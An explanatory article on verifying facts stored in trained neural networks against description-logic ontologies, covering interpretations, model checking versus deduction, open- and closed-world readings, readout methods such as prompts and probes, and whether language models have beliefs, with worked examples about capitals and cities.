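# Verifying the facts stored in trained models against ontology constraints

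## What do ontology, stored knowledge and formal verification mean?

In computer science, an ontology is a set of logical axioms about which classes the things in a domain belong to and which relations hold between them. For example, the axioms might include "every capital is a city" and "no city is a country". Doctors, biologists and geoscientists use ontologies to fix the meaning of their terms and to let software draw conclusions from data. A neural network trained on text can also answer questions about capitals and cities, but nobody wrote axioms into it, and it computes its answers from numbers adjusted during training. Verifying the network's facts against an ontology means testing whether what it has learned obeys the axioms or, in favourable cases, proving that it does.

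The terms used here come from logic, hardware and software verification, and machine learning, fields that sometimes use the same word for different things.

### An ontology of capitals

Most ontologies use a description logic, one of a family of formal languages. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) describes most of these languages as decidable fragments of first-order logic, which means that a program can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows. Description logics are the logical basis of OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

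A description logic has names for concepts (also known as classes), which are sets of things, for roles, which are relations between two things, and for individuals. City, Capital and Country are concepts, capitalOf and locatedIn are roles, and paris and france are individual names. Five axioms make up a small ontology:

| Axiom | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ⊑ City | Every capital is a city. | The set of capitals lies inside the set of cities. |
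| City ⊓ Country ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both a city and a country. | The two sets have no common member. |
| ∃capitalOf.⊤ ⊑ Capital | Whatever is the capital of something is a capital. | The first member of every capitalOf pair is in the set of capitals. |
| capitalOf ⊑ locatedIn | Whatever is the capital of a place is located in that place. | Every capitalOf pair is also a locatedIn pair. |
| Country ⊑ ≤1 capitalOf⁻.⊤ | No country has two capitals. | For each country there is at most one capitalOf pair that ends in it. |

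The sign ⊑ means "is included in", ⊓ gives the overlap of two sets, ⊤ is the set of everything and ⊥ is the empty set. The expression ∃capitalOf.⊤ is the set of things that are the capital of at least one thing. In the last axiom, the raised minus reverses the role, so capitalOf⁻ leads from a country to its capital, and ≤1 allows the country at most one capital. Krisnadhi and Hitzler's *Description Logics* also lists a broader axiom, which makes a role functional. Applied to capitalOf⁻, it would prevent anything, including a province, from having two capitals.

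Ontologies in practical use have much the same form but are larger. For example, *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) follows the medical ontology SNOMED CT in defining penicillamine nephropathy as a renal disease whose site is the kidney structure and whose cause is penicillamine.

The axioms about capitals are geographically open to dispute, because Singapore is both a city and a country, and South Africa has three capitals. People choose what an ontology specifies, so a network may violate it by storing a correct fact.

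An ontology's general axioms form its TBox ("terminological"), and its facts about named individuals form its ABox ("assertional"). *An Introduction to Description Logic*, by Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, compares the TBox to a database schema and the ABox to the data. Krötzsch and colleagues put axioms that concern only roles, such as capitalOf ⊑ locatedIn, into a third box, but add that the grouping is a convention with no logical significance.

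An ABox might contain two facts, Country(france) and capitalOf(paris, france). One can also write the second fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The third axiom then implies that Paris is a capital, the first that it is a city, and the fourth that it is located in France. Since France is a country and nothing is both a city and a country, Paris and France must be different things, which the ABox alone does not establish.

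### Interpretation, satisfaction and entailment

To a reasoner, the program that draws such conclusions, the names mean nothing beyond what the axioms require of them. It would treat capitalOf no differently under the name r17. Meaning comes from an interpretation, which consists of a non-empty set of things, its domain, and an assignment: each concept gets a subset of the domain, each role a set of ordered pairs, and each individual name one element. Here is an interpretation whose domain has three elements p, l and f, for Paris, Lyon and France:

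- City = {p, l}, Capital = {p}, Country = {f}
- capitalOf = {(p, f)}, locatedIn = {(p, f), (l, f)}
- the name paris stands for p, and france for f

An interpretation satisfies an axiom if the axiom is true in it. Capital ⊑ City is true here because {p} is a subset of {p, l}. City and Country have no common element. The only capitalOf pair starts at p, which is in Capital, and the same pair occurs in locatedIn. f has just one capital. The interpretation satisfies all five axioms and both facts in the ABox.

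An ontology is consistent if at least one interpretation satisfies it, so the interpretation with these three elements shows that the capital ontology is consistent. An ontology entails an axiom if the axiom is true in every interpretation that satisfies the ontology, whatever its domain. The derivation above shows that the capital ontology entails City(paris).

Adding capitalOf(lyon, france) to the ABox leaves the ontology consistent, because description logics do not assume that different names stand for different things. The fifth axiom then implies that Lyon and Paris are the same city. The ontology becomes inconsistent only with the further assertion that lyon and paris are different. It then entails every statement, including that France is a city, because no interpretation can satisfy the ontology and make the statement false.

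Reasoners find entailments by deduction, because there are infinitely many interpretations, some with infinite domains, and no program can go through them one at a time. A tableau reasoner, the usual kind for the richer logics, assumes that the conclusion is false and tries to build an interpretation on that assumption. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the conclusion follows.

The worst-case time for this depends on the logic. The first four axioms stay within the EL family of description logics, and Krötzsch and colleagues report that all standard reasoning tasks there take polynomial time. The fifth axiom needs a reversed role and a limit on number. Among the logics Krisnadhi and Hitzler survey, SHIF supports both, and reasoning in it takes exponential time in the worst case. Ozaki notes that entailment is undecidable in full first-order logic.

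A reasoner is sound if everything it derives really follows, and complete if it derives everything that follows. Description logic systems are usually both, according to *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016). Early systems were often incomplete because they compared the syntactic form of concepts. This method was fast, but according to Baader and colleagues it missed some entailments in all but very simple languages.

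### One structure, or every structure

In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) count a technique as formal if it produces something that an independent tool could check, such as a proof or a counterexample. They also note that verification needs a specification, because nobody can show that a system is correct without first defining what correct means. An ontology can serve as that specification, and there are two ways to check something against it. Model checking tests whether one given structure satisfies a formula. Deductive verification proves, from a description of a system, that a property holds in every case the description allows.

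The three elements above illustrate the difference. The candidate axiom Country ⊑ ∃capitalOf⁻.⊤, which is not in the ontology, means that every country has a capital. Model checking tests it by inspection. The only country is f, and the pair (p, f) gives it a capital, so the axiom passes.

The five axioms do not guarantee the candidate axiom. If we delete the pair (p, f) from capitalOf and change nothing else, all five still hold, because none of them requires any capitalOf pair to exist. But f is now a country without a capital, so the candidate axiom fails deductive verification, with f as the counterexample. Adding the fact capitalOf(paris, france) to the description would exclude only this counterexample. Domains may contain things that have no name, so a fourth, nameless country without a capital would still break the axiom.

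By contrast, no list of elements is needed to prove that nothing which is the capital of something is a country. If some x were both, it would be a capital by the third axiom, therefore a city by the first, and therefore not a country by the second, which is a contradiction. The proof applies to domains of any size, including infinite ones.

In hardware and software engineering, the structure is usually a graph of the states a system can be in, and the formula describes how the system may behave over time. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, that the idea met with confusion in the early 1980s because logicians had not thought truth in a single given structure an interesting problem. The idea was attractive because a machine could do the whole check and produce a counterexample when a property failed. For one widely used logic of time, the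 running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph and of the formula, but the graph can be very large, because a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states.

Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* describes deduction as having roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to model checking. Deduction can handle infinitely many states, but it often needs human guidance, and a failed proof normally yields no counterexample, so the user has to work out whether the property or the proof is at fault. The basic method is a form of induction. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and grows by 2 forever, and we want to prove that it never shows 7. We can't check every state because there are infinitely many. Induction on the claim itself also fails, because a counter at 5 satisfies the claim but would show 7 a step later. But we can use induction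 to prove the stronger statement that the counter is always even, since 0 is even and adding 2 keeps it even. This implies that the counter never shows 7.

This rule is sound. Uribe also calls it relatively complete, meaning that a suitable stronger statement exists for every true claim of this kind, and the proof succeeds if its ordinary logical steps can be proved. Finding the stronger statement can be the hard part. More generally, a verification tool is called sound if it never approves a false property and complete if it always reaches a verdict.

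In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli relates the two approaches to an old duality in logic between proofs and structures, and reports a feeling among researchers that only a combination of the two will cope with really complex systems. Trained networks can call for either approach. A network's answers about a fixed list of places can form one structure, which a program can check. A claim about every possible input needs a proof, and special solvers exist for this.

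The word "model" has two meanings here. In machine learning it means a trained network, while in logic a model of an ontology is an interpretation that satisfies all its axioms. Model checking takes its name from the logical sense. A language model therefore can't be a model of the capital ontology, or of any other, until somebody defines how to derive an interpretation from it.

### What a missing fact means

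Suppose now that the ontology does include the axiom that every country has a capital, and that the ABox contains Country(chad) but no capital for Chad. A description logic reasoner finds no contradiction and infers that Chad has a capital, even though the ABox doesn't name it. The reasoner makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement is false only if the ontology implies that it is false. Databases usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from the record as false. Under that assumption, Chad has no capital, so the missing entry is an error.

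The choice also changes what an axiom does. A reasoner given only the fact capitalOf(paris, france) can use the ontology's third axiom to infer that Paris is a capital. A database that enforced the same statement as a constraint would raise an error, because it has no entry for Paris among the capitals. Krötzsch and colleagues say that confusing axioms with constraints is a very common source of modelling errors.

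If every unlisted fact is false, different names refer to different things, and only the named things exist, then a list of facts fixes exactly one interpretation. A program can check the axioms directly in that interpretation, as in model checking. Under the open-world reading, the same list allows many interpretations, and covering them all requires deduction. Anyone who collects facts from a network faces the same choice. If a language model gives no capital for Chad, for example, they have to decide whether to treat that as a denial that Chad has a capital or as missing information.

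### Networks, weights and embeddings

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer computes σ(Wx + b) from its input x. It multiplies x by a table of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and applies a simple function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, to each result. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, which start out random. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

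Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for one input. A trained network uses the same weights for a question about Paris as for a question about Chad, but the activations differ.

A network can only process numbers, so an embedding represents each word or individual as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these vectors so that things with similar patterns in the data tend to lie close together. Some embeddings also cover concepts and roles. In *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023) assign a point to each individual and a region of the space to each concept. They assign each role a region in a space with twice as many dimensions, where each point combines the coordinates of two points from the original space. Paris is then a city if its point lies in the City region, and Capital ⊑ City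 holds if the Capital region lies inside the City region. Such an embedding is an interpretation in the logical sense, with the points of the space as its domain.

A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers that pass information between positions in the text with feedforward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), that work on each position separately. Training consists largely of predicting the next token across enormous collections of text. A good language model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", although no line of its code contains that fact.

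### Why a learned fact has no address

In a database, the fact that Paris is the capital of France can be one row. A program can find that row by its key and change or delete it without touching the others.

Researchers know roughly where language models store such information. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies that traced or edited facts inside language models, and finds strong evidence that the MLP layers are one place where they store facts. The mechanism resembles a key-value lookup. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in terms of features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to entities or properties. On this account, an MLP layer responds to a combination of features, such as "France" and "capital city", and its second weight matrix adds associated information to the activations, in this case information that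 makes "Paris" more probable.

That is only a little like a row, because a layer can recall several facts at once and its weights do not divide into one private portion per fact. The facts are also densely packed. The studies of scale reviewed in *MLPs are Hebbians* found that the number of facts in trained networks grows with network size at the best rate that theory allows.

Researchers disagree about how precisely a fact can be located in a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search of seven language models from five families for single neurons (single entries in the activations) that act as access points to one entity. The search found candidates in the early layers of all seven models, and the neurons stayed the same when the prompt used an alias, an acronym, a misspelling or another language. Causal tests gave clear support only in Qwen2.5-7B, and the evidence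 was weaker in the other six. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the contrary view, as its title states. Even a perfect neuron for Paris would locate only the city, not the statement that Paris is the capital of France.

Facts learned by a network also behave differently from rows in a database. *The Future of Facts* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that fine-tuning a network (training it further after its initial training) on sentences of the form "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". A single row linking Paris and France can be used to answer both what the capital of France is and which country Paris is the capital of, but a network may answer one question correctly and fail the other. The paper also distinguishes recalling a fact from recognizing it, and finds that these abilities emerge at different points in training. Asking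 a network to name the capital of France and asking it whether Paris is the capital can therefore give different results about what it has learned, even though the weights are the same.

Defining a network's stored knowledge therefore requires a readout, a procedure that turns the network's outputs, activations or weights into truth values for statements. The stored knowledge is the set of facts that this readout attributes to the network.

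## What does a specification refer to when knowledge is spread over weights?

Two people can choose different readouts for the same network and disagree about whether it satisfies a given axiom. Ordinary software largely avoids this problem because its specification refers to things the programmer has already named.

### What a proof about code refers to

Suppose a program keeps two sets of place names, capitals and cities, both empty at first. Its one operation, addCapital(c), adds the name c to both sets. A programmer can attach a precondition, which must hold before the operation runs, for example that c is a place name. A postcondition must hold afterwards, for example that c is in capitals. An invariant must hold at the start and after every operation, for example that every member of capitals is also in cities. This invariant is easy to prove because it holds for two empty sets, and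 adding the same name to both can't break it. The invariant is the axiom Capital ⊑ City, and it refers to two variables in the program.

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program, which must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points in a few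 weeks, and the core of the Rocq proof checker checked them.

The guarantee applies to a formal description of the computer, with a single thread, a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory. It does not rule out other kinds of bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about AI-written proofs in general, that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

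That choice is harder for facts stored in a network. A weight matrix contains no variable called capitals and no entry for Paris. The network also has no obvious place for an invariant, because the activations between two layers are thousands of numbers and nobody has stated what must be true of them.

Preconditions and postconditions do survive, but they concern numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual problem as follows. Given a network f, a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its outputs, decide whether

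for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false.

For some networks, engineers can write a specification that refers only to inputs and outputs. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice. One of the benchmark's original properties states that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers could write this property because each input is a specific measurement and each output has a fixed meaning.

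The individual numbers in a language model's input don't correspond to properties such as being a capital, so nobody can write a precondition for that property on the first coordinate of the vector for "Paris". Deciding which inputs a specification should cover is also hard. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so people often approximate them by small regions around the training examples. VNN-LIB, the standard language for these specifications, can't express properties of a network's hidden neurons, which is where one would look for a stored fact.

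### The embedding gap

An axiom about capitals describes places, but a verifier works on vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the embedding gap. They write e for the function that encodes an object as a vector, f for the network, and u for the function that decodes the network's output. Users care about the composition of all three, u ∘ f ∘ e.

Take a travel guide that prints a city map for every capital it lists. It relies on a small classifier that gives each place a score for Capital and a score for City. A proof that the guide works needs a property at each of three levels:

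- The network property is that for every vector in some region R, if the Capital score is above 0.5, then so is the City score.
- The solution property is that every place which the decoded network classifies as a capital is also one that it classifies as a city.
- The program property is that the guide prints a city map for every capital it lists.

A verifier proves the network property. One must then show that any network with this property has the solution property, and that any classifier with the solution property makes the guide work. The step from vectors to places requires e to map every place into R and u to count a score above 0.5 as true. Analyzing the weights cannot establish either requirement, because neither concerns the weights.

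Most vectors encode nothing in the domain. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be Yes or No, which a programmer encodes as 1 or 0. A specification can list the two permitted values as alternatives, but each added alternative drastically increases the computation needed for verification. The most common solution is therefore to allow every number from 0 to 1, including values like 0.97 that mean nothing.

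Under this simplification, a proof over the whole region R still holds for every place in it, but a counterexample may be a vector somewhere between Paris and Canberra that encodes no place. The verifier then reports a failure even though the axiom may hold for every real place. The specification language Vehicle lets users state e and u in the specification, and Cordeiro and colleagues know of no other language that supports this.

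Together, e and u make up a readout. For the classifier, both can be short functions. For a language model, e also includes the wording of the question, and u includes the rule that turns token probabilities into "true" or "false".

### Four readouts

Like an interpretation in logic, a readout has to supply individuals, classes and a condition for truth. Four main kinds of readout are in use or under study.

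| Readout | Individuals | Classes | A statement counts as true if | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Names inserted into a question | Question wordings | the probability of the right kind of answer reaches a threshold | Answers to other wordings |
| Probe on activations | Names in the sentences that the network processes | Predicates in those sentences | the probe classifies the activations as "true" | Whether the network uses what the probe detects |
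| Weights as axioms | Input vectors | Units of the network | the unit's activation is high enough | Whatever does not line up with a nameable unit |
| Extracted database | Names in a table | Types recorded in the table | the table contains it | Confidence, and facts that nobody asked for |

Prompts are the easiest to use because they need no access to the weights, but they yield probabilities rather than truth values. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) count a statement of the form "this token is a valid continuation here" as true if its probability exceeds a threshold. They found that raw probabilities work poorly for this because many acceptable continuations share the total. A small language model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". At a threshold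 of one half, both would count as false. Richardson and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities to account for how many continuations were plausible, which gave 0.58 and 0.001. Only the sensible sentence then counts as true, so the facts one attributes to the network depend on the rescaling, even though the network itself is unchanged.

Whether a network appears to know a fact also depends on the wording of the prompt. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a network may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Under the protocol used in much of the research, one correct completion is enough for the network to count as knowing the fact. Under a stricter readout that required the same answer for every paraphrase on a list, the same network would count as knowing fewer facts.

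A probe is a separate, usually small, model that receives a network's activations but not the text that produced them, and predicts whether the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. People train many probes on sentences they have labelled true or false, so their choice of sentences affects what the probes detect. Herrmann and Levinstein describe retesting probes by Azaria and Mitchell, whose data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The original probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in sentences without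 negation.

One can also read axioms off the weights without prompts, by treating each unit as a class and each connection as a weighted axiom. This yields general axioms directly, but it requires units that correspond to concepts people can name, and few units in a language model correspond to a class such as Capital.

For the last readout, people prompt a language model systematically and store its answers as triples in a database. The result has rows, keys and types, so a reasoner can check it like any other set of facts, but the verdict applies to the table rather than to the model. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) describes language models as "approximate models of factual information" and contrasts them with databases. If a database violates its constraints, a system can rewrite a query so that it returns only answers that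 obey them, and the contents of the tables determine the result. It is unclear what a language model will return for the rewritten query, because nobody can inspect its contents in the same way.

### One network, two verdicts

Suppose a language model answers "Is X a capital?" and "Is X a city?" with these invented probabilities of "yes":

| Place | Capital | City |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.98 | 0.99 |
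| Canberra | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the capitals are Paris and Canberra, and all three places are cities. The network satisfies Capital ⊑ City.

Suppose a user builds a database from the same network by asking it to list facts about each place. For Paris it produces "is a city" and "is the capital of France". For Lyon it produces "is a city". For Canberra it produces "is the capital of Australia" and "lies in the Australian Capital Territory", but nothing about being a city, perhaps because texts about Canberra rarely mention it. If the user counts every place that is the capital of something as a capital and treats missing entries as false, Canberra is a capital but not a city, and the network violates the axiom that every capital is a city. Under the open-world assumption, there is no violation, because a missing entry is treated as unknown.

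Even without the database, the verdict depends on the threshold. At 0.8, Canberra still counts as a capital but no longer as a city, so the axiom fails. At 0.9, Canberra is not a capital either, and the axiom holds again. Raising the threshold can therefore create a violation or remove one. A place violates the axiom at threshold t exactly when its City score is below t and its Capital score is at least t. The axiom holds at every threshold if and only if no place has a higher score for Capital than for City. A verifier can check this condition to get a result that doesn't depend on t, but it is stricter than the axiom at any one threshold.

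All of these readouts are valid, but they measure different properties of the network, so the claim "the network satisfies Capital ⊑ City" is incomplete unless it specifies which property is meant.

### Consistency, conformity, truth and closure

A fixed readout attributes a set of facts K to the network. K might have any of four properties, which discussions of reliable language models often fail to distinguish.

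| Property | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one interpretation satisfies everything in K. | K contains both City(paris) and its denial. |
| Conformity | K violates none of the ontology's axioms. | K contains City(paris) and Country(paris). |
| Truth | Everything in K is true of the actual world. | K contains capitalOf(lyon, france). |
| Closure | K contains every fact that follows from K and the axioms. | K contains Capital(paris) but not City(paris). |

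Conformity depends on how one treats missing facts. Under the open-world assumption, K conforms if some interpretation satisfies both K and the axioms. A set that contains Capital(paris) but not City(paris) therefore conforms but fails closure. Under the closed-world assumption, K fixes a single interpretation and conforms if that interpretation satisfies the axioms. The same set then fails both conformity and closure.

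Under the closed-world assumption, conformity guarantees closure for simple facts about named individuals. The interpretation built from K satisfies both K and the axioms, so any such fact they entail must be true in it, and the only such facts true in it are those in K.

Closure can fail even when a network answers the general question correctly. For example, it may answer "yes" to "Is every capital a city?" and "Is Canberra a capital?", but "no" to "Is Canberra a city?" Asking a network about an axiom therefore does not replace checking the axiom on individuals. Mousavi and Termehchy hypothesize that a language model might represent some constraints themselves, wholly or partly, in addition to facts that obey them. If so, a network could store a rule along with facts that break it.

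A set of facts can be consistent, conforming and closed and still be false. Swapping the names paris and lyon throughout a set of true facts with all three properties produces a new set that contains capitalOf(lyon, france), Capital(lyon), City(lyon) and locatedIn(lyon, france). The five axioms of the capital ontology contain no names of individuals, so each one that held before the swap still holds. The new set therefore keeps all three properties, even though capitalOf(lyon, france) is false.

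A check against general axioms therefore can't detect a network that has systematically confused two cities. Detecting the confusion requires adding facts to the ontology, for example that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris and Lyon are different. The swapped set would then give France two capitals and break the fifth axiom. But this covers only the places named in the added facts, and it relies on reference data that must be collected and kept up to date.

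In the other direction, truth does imply consistency, because the actual world satisfies every true statement. Truth does not imply closure, because a network might store the fact that Paris is a capital without storing anything about whether it is a city. It also does not imply conformity, because the ontology can be wrong.

South Africa, for example, has three capitals, with the executive in Pretoria, Parliament in Cape Town and the Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein. Suppose a readout attributes all three capitalOf facts to a network, along with the fact that South Africa is a country. If the ontology also states that the three cities are different, these facts contradict the fifth axiom.

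Here the network's facts are correct. Deleting two of the three would make the network conform to the axioms but would remove two true statements. Correcting the ontology would be better, for example by replacing the fifth axiom with one that allows each country at most one executive capital, and by adding roles for the legislative and judicial capitals. A failed check shows only that the network and the axioms are inconsistent, so someone who knows the domain has to decide which to change.

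Some readouts would hide this disagreement. If a program asks "What is the capital of South Africa?" and keeps only the most probable answer, it will record exactly one capital for South Africa, and the same goes for every other country. The fifth axiom then holds whatever the weights contain, because the readout can't produce a violation. Passing a check is evidence about a network only if some network could have failed it with the same readout.

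### Does a network have beliefs to verify?

So far, the talk of a network's facts has been shorthand for what a readout attributes to it. Some people object that there is nothing behind the shorthand. Their argument has the following steps:

1. An ontology states what is true in a domain, so one can only check it against something that takes statements to be true.
2. To take a statement to be true is to believe it.
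3. All that a language model does is predict sequences of tokens.
4. A system that only predicts sequences has no beliefs.
5. So a language model contains nothing that one could check against an ontology.

Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan, who made a version of the middle part of this argument in 2022 when he wrote that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it does is sequence prediction. They reply that he is inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticises attempts to debunk the idea that language models have mental states. It defends a modest view on which a network's beliefs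 need not be equivalent to human ones, just as people can ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs work exactly as human beliefs do.

The reply removes a reason to deny that networks have beliefs, but it does not show that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to either answer and propose that an internal representation should meet each of four conditions to some degree before it counts as belief-like.

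The first condition is accuracy, meaning that the representation should mostly mark true statements as true on settled questions that the network should be able to answer. Accuracy isn't enough, because on settled questions many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires logical consistency, or something near it, and the same result when a sentence is rephrased. A method that can read off a belief about "Paris is in France" and one about "Proust was a French author" should also handle the two joined by "and". One can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. But what most people in the West believe can be about as coherent as what is true, so a coherent representation might be of those beliefs rather than of the truth.

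Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction in activation space separating true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

The last condition is that the network relies on the representation when it produces text. To test this, researchers can shift the activations for "Paris is in France" from the side of true sentences to the side of false ones. If the network then gets worse at judging whether the sentence is true, and the same happens with other sentences, this is evidence that it relies on the representation.

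These conditions overlap with the properties of K. Checking facts against an ontology is in effect a test of coherence. Accuracy needs more care, since it is both a condition for having found a belief and something a verifier may want to report. If someone picks the probe with the most accurate results on a set of facts, then cites those same results as evidence that the network's facts are true, they have learned nothing new about the network.

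For Fierro and colleagues, the question is what it would take for a network to know something, and they translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. The simplest is true belief, with a demanding notion of belief that they write as belief⁺. A network believes⁺ a statement p if three things hold: it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives, it believes everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies that p is false. The other definitions ask instead for

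- a justification, such as a rationale that the network can provide,
- membership in some bank of known statements,
- a belief that comes about only because the network aims at truth, or
- a belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters, though not necessarily about everything that follows.

According to Fierro and colleagues, most research that measures knowledge in language models relies loosely on true belief⁺ or on correct predictions, but tests only whether the model completes a sentence correctly. Their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists found that the two groups prefer different definitions of knowledge.

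Belief⁺ is a poor readout for verification because it guarantees part of the result. If Canberra is a capital but not a city according to a network, then relative to the axioms the network does not believe⁺ that Canberra is a capital. The fact is therefore left out of K, and the checker misses the violation. It would find that whatever follows from any one member of K is also in K, and that no member contradicts another. Only violations that involve several facts together, such as two different capitals for one country, could still show up. A network full of errors would appear to have little knowledge, nearly all of it consistent with the axioms. The weaker notion of belief as high confidence lets a verifier find the errors.

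Even if networks have beliefs, their answers need not express them. Philosophers illustrate the difference with Moore's paradox: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because an assertion presents the speaker as believing what she says. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models with sentences of this kind about 200 statements. Overall, the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was reading the words from a worksheet rather than asserting them, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when the same models did not.

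The models thus seemed to know that assertion requires belief. But Zheng and colleagues then asked the same models what a speaker could say in a given situation, and separately what situation a speaker might be in if she said a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, and in their written reasoning the models recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". These results weaken the inference that because a model knows the rule, its answers must express its beliefs. They don't show that the models assert things they do not believe, since the experiments concern how models judge an imaginary speaker.

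*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers more support for describing models in terms of beliefs. It considers whether a single underlying belief state could explain a model's various outputs. This was not necessarily a useful way to describe early language models, but the outputs of highly capable ones are coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well. The paper leaves open whether such a state should be called "belief", and notes that MASK, a test of whether models lie, assumes there are beliefs that one can elicit and compare with what the model says.

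Verification does not require settling whether a network has beliefs. Checking an axiom requires truth values for statements, and a fixed, stated readout provides them whether or not the network believes anything. The engineers who specified the collision-avoidance network needed to know what its inputs and outputs stood for, not whether it had beliefs about other aircraft. Similarly, one can verify that the facts attributed to a language model satisfy Capital ⊑ City for a given readout, set of weights and list of places.

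Such a result holds only for the readout it names, and later users of the network will word their questions differently. The conditions for belief can help a verifier with this problem. If a representation gives the same result for every paraphrase, works across subjects and demonstrably influences what the network writes, checking it provides some evidence about untested answers. If it does none of these things, the safest readout to verify is the one the application will use, with the same prompts and threshold.

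## Can a trained embedding of an ontology be checked axiom by axiom?

An embedding made of regions and points is already an interpretation of the ontology, so each axiom can be checked by examining the geometry. A language model's facts can be checked only after someone designs a way to read them out.

### When a geometric interpretation satisfies an axiom

Write η(A) for the region of class A and η(r) for the region of role r, which contains pairs of points. The region of ∃r.A contains every point x that η(r) pairs with some point y in η(A). Lacerda and colleagues then carry over the usual conditions for satisfaction:

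| Axiom | Condition on the regions |
|---|---|
| A ⊑ B | η(A) lies inside η(B). |
| A ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥ | η(A) and η(B) have no common point. |
| ∃r.A ⊑ B | Whenever η(r) contains (x, y) and y is in η(A), x is in η(B). |
| r ⊑ s | Every pair in η(r) is also in η(s). |

The embedding methods ELEm and EmEL++ use balls, which need only a centre and a radius, but the overlap of two balls is not a ball. ELBE, BoxEL and Box²EL use boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because the overlap of two such boxes is always a box. Both shapes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points.

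Negation is harder because the space outside a box is not convex. Cone embeddings avoid this by representing each class as a cone and its negation as the opposite cone. In the plane, City could be the quadrant where neither coordinate is negative, and "not a city" the quadrant where neither is positive. An entity placed inside either of the other two quadrants is in neither region, so the embedding doesn't determine whether it is a city.

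### Checking the capital ontology with boxes

Suppose training has produced these boxes in the plane:

- Capital = [2, 3] × [2, 3]
- City = [1, 4] × [1, 4]
- Country = [5, 7] × [1, 4]

Comparing a few interval endpoints proves two axioms about infinitely many points. Capital ⊑ City holds if, in each dimension, the Capital interval starts no earlier and ends no later than the City interval. That takes four comparisons, and all four succeed. City ⊓ Country ⊑ ⊥ holds if the intervals do not meet in at least one dimension. In the first dimension, City ends at 4 and Country starts at 5, so this axiom holds too.

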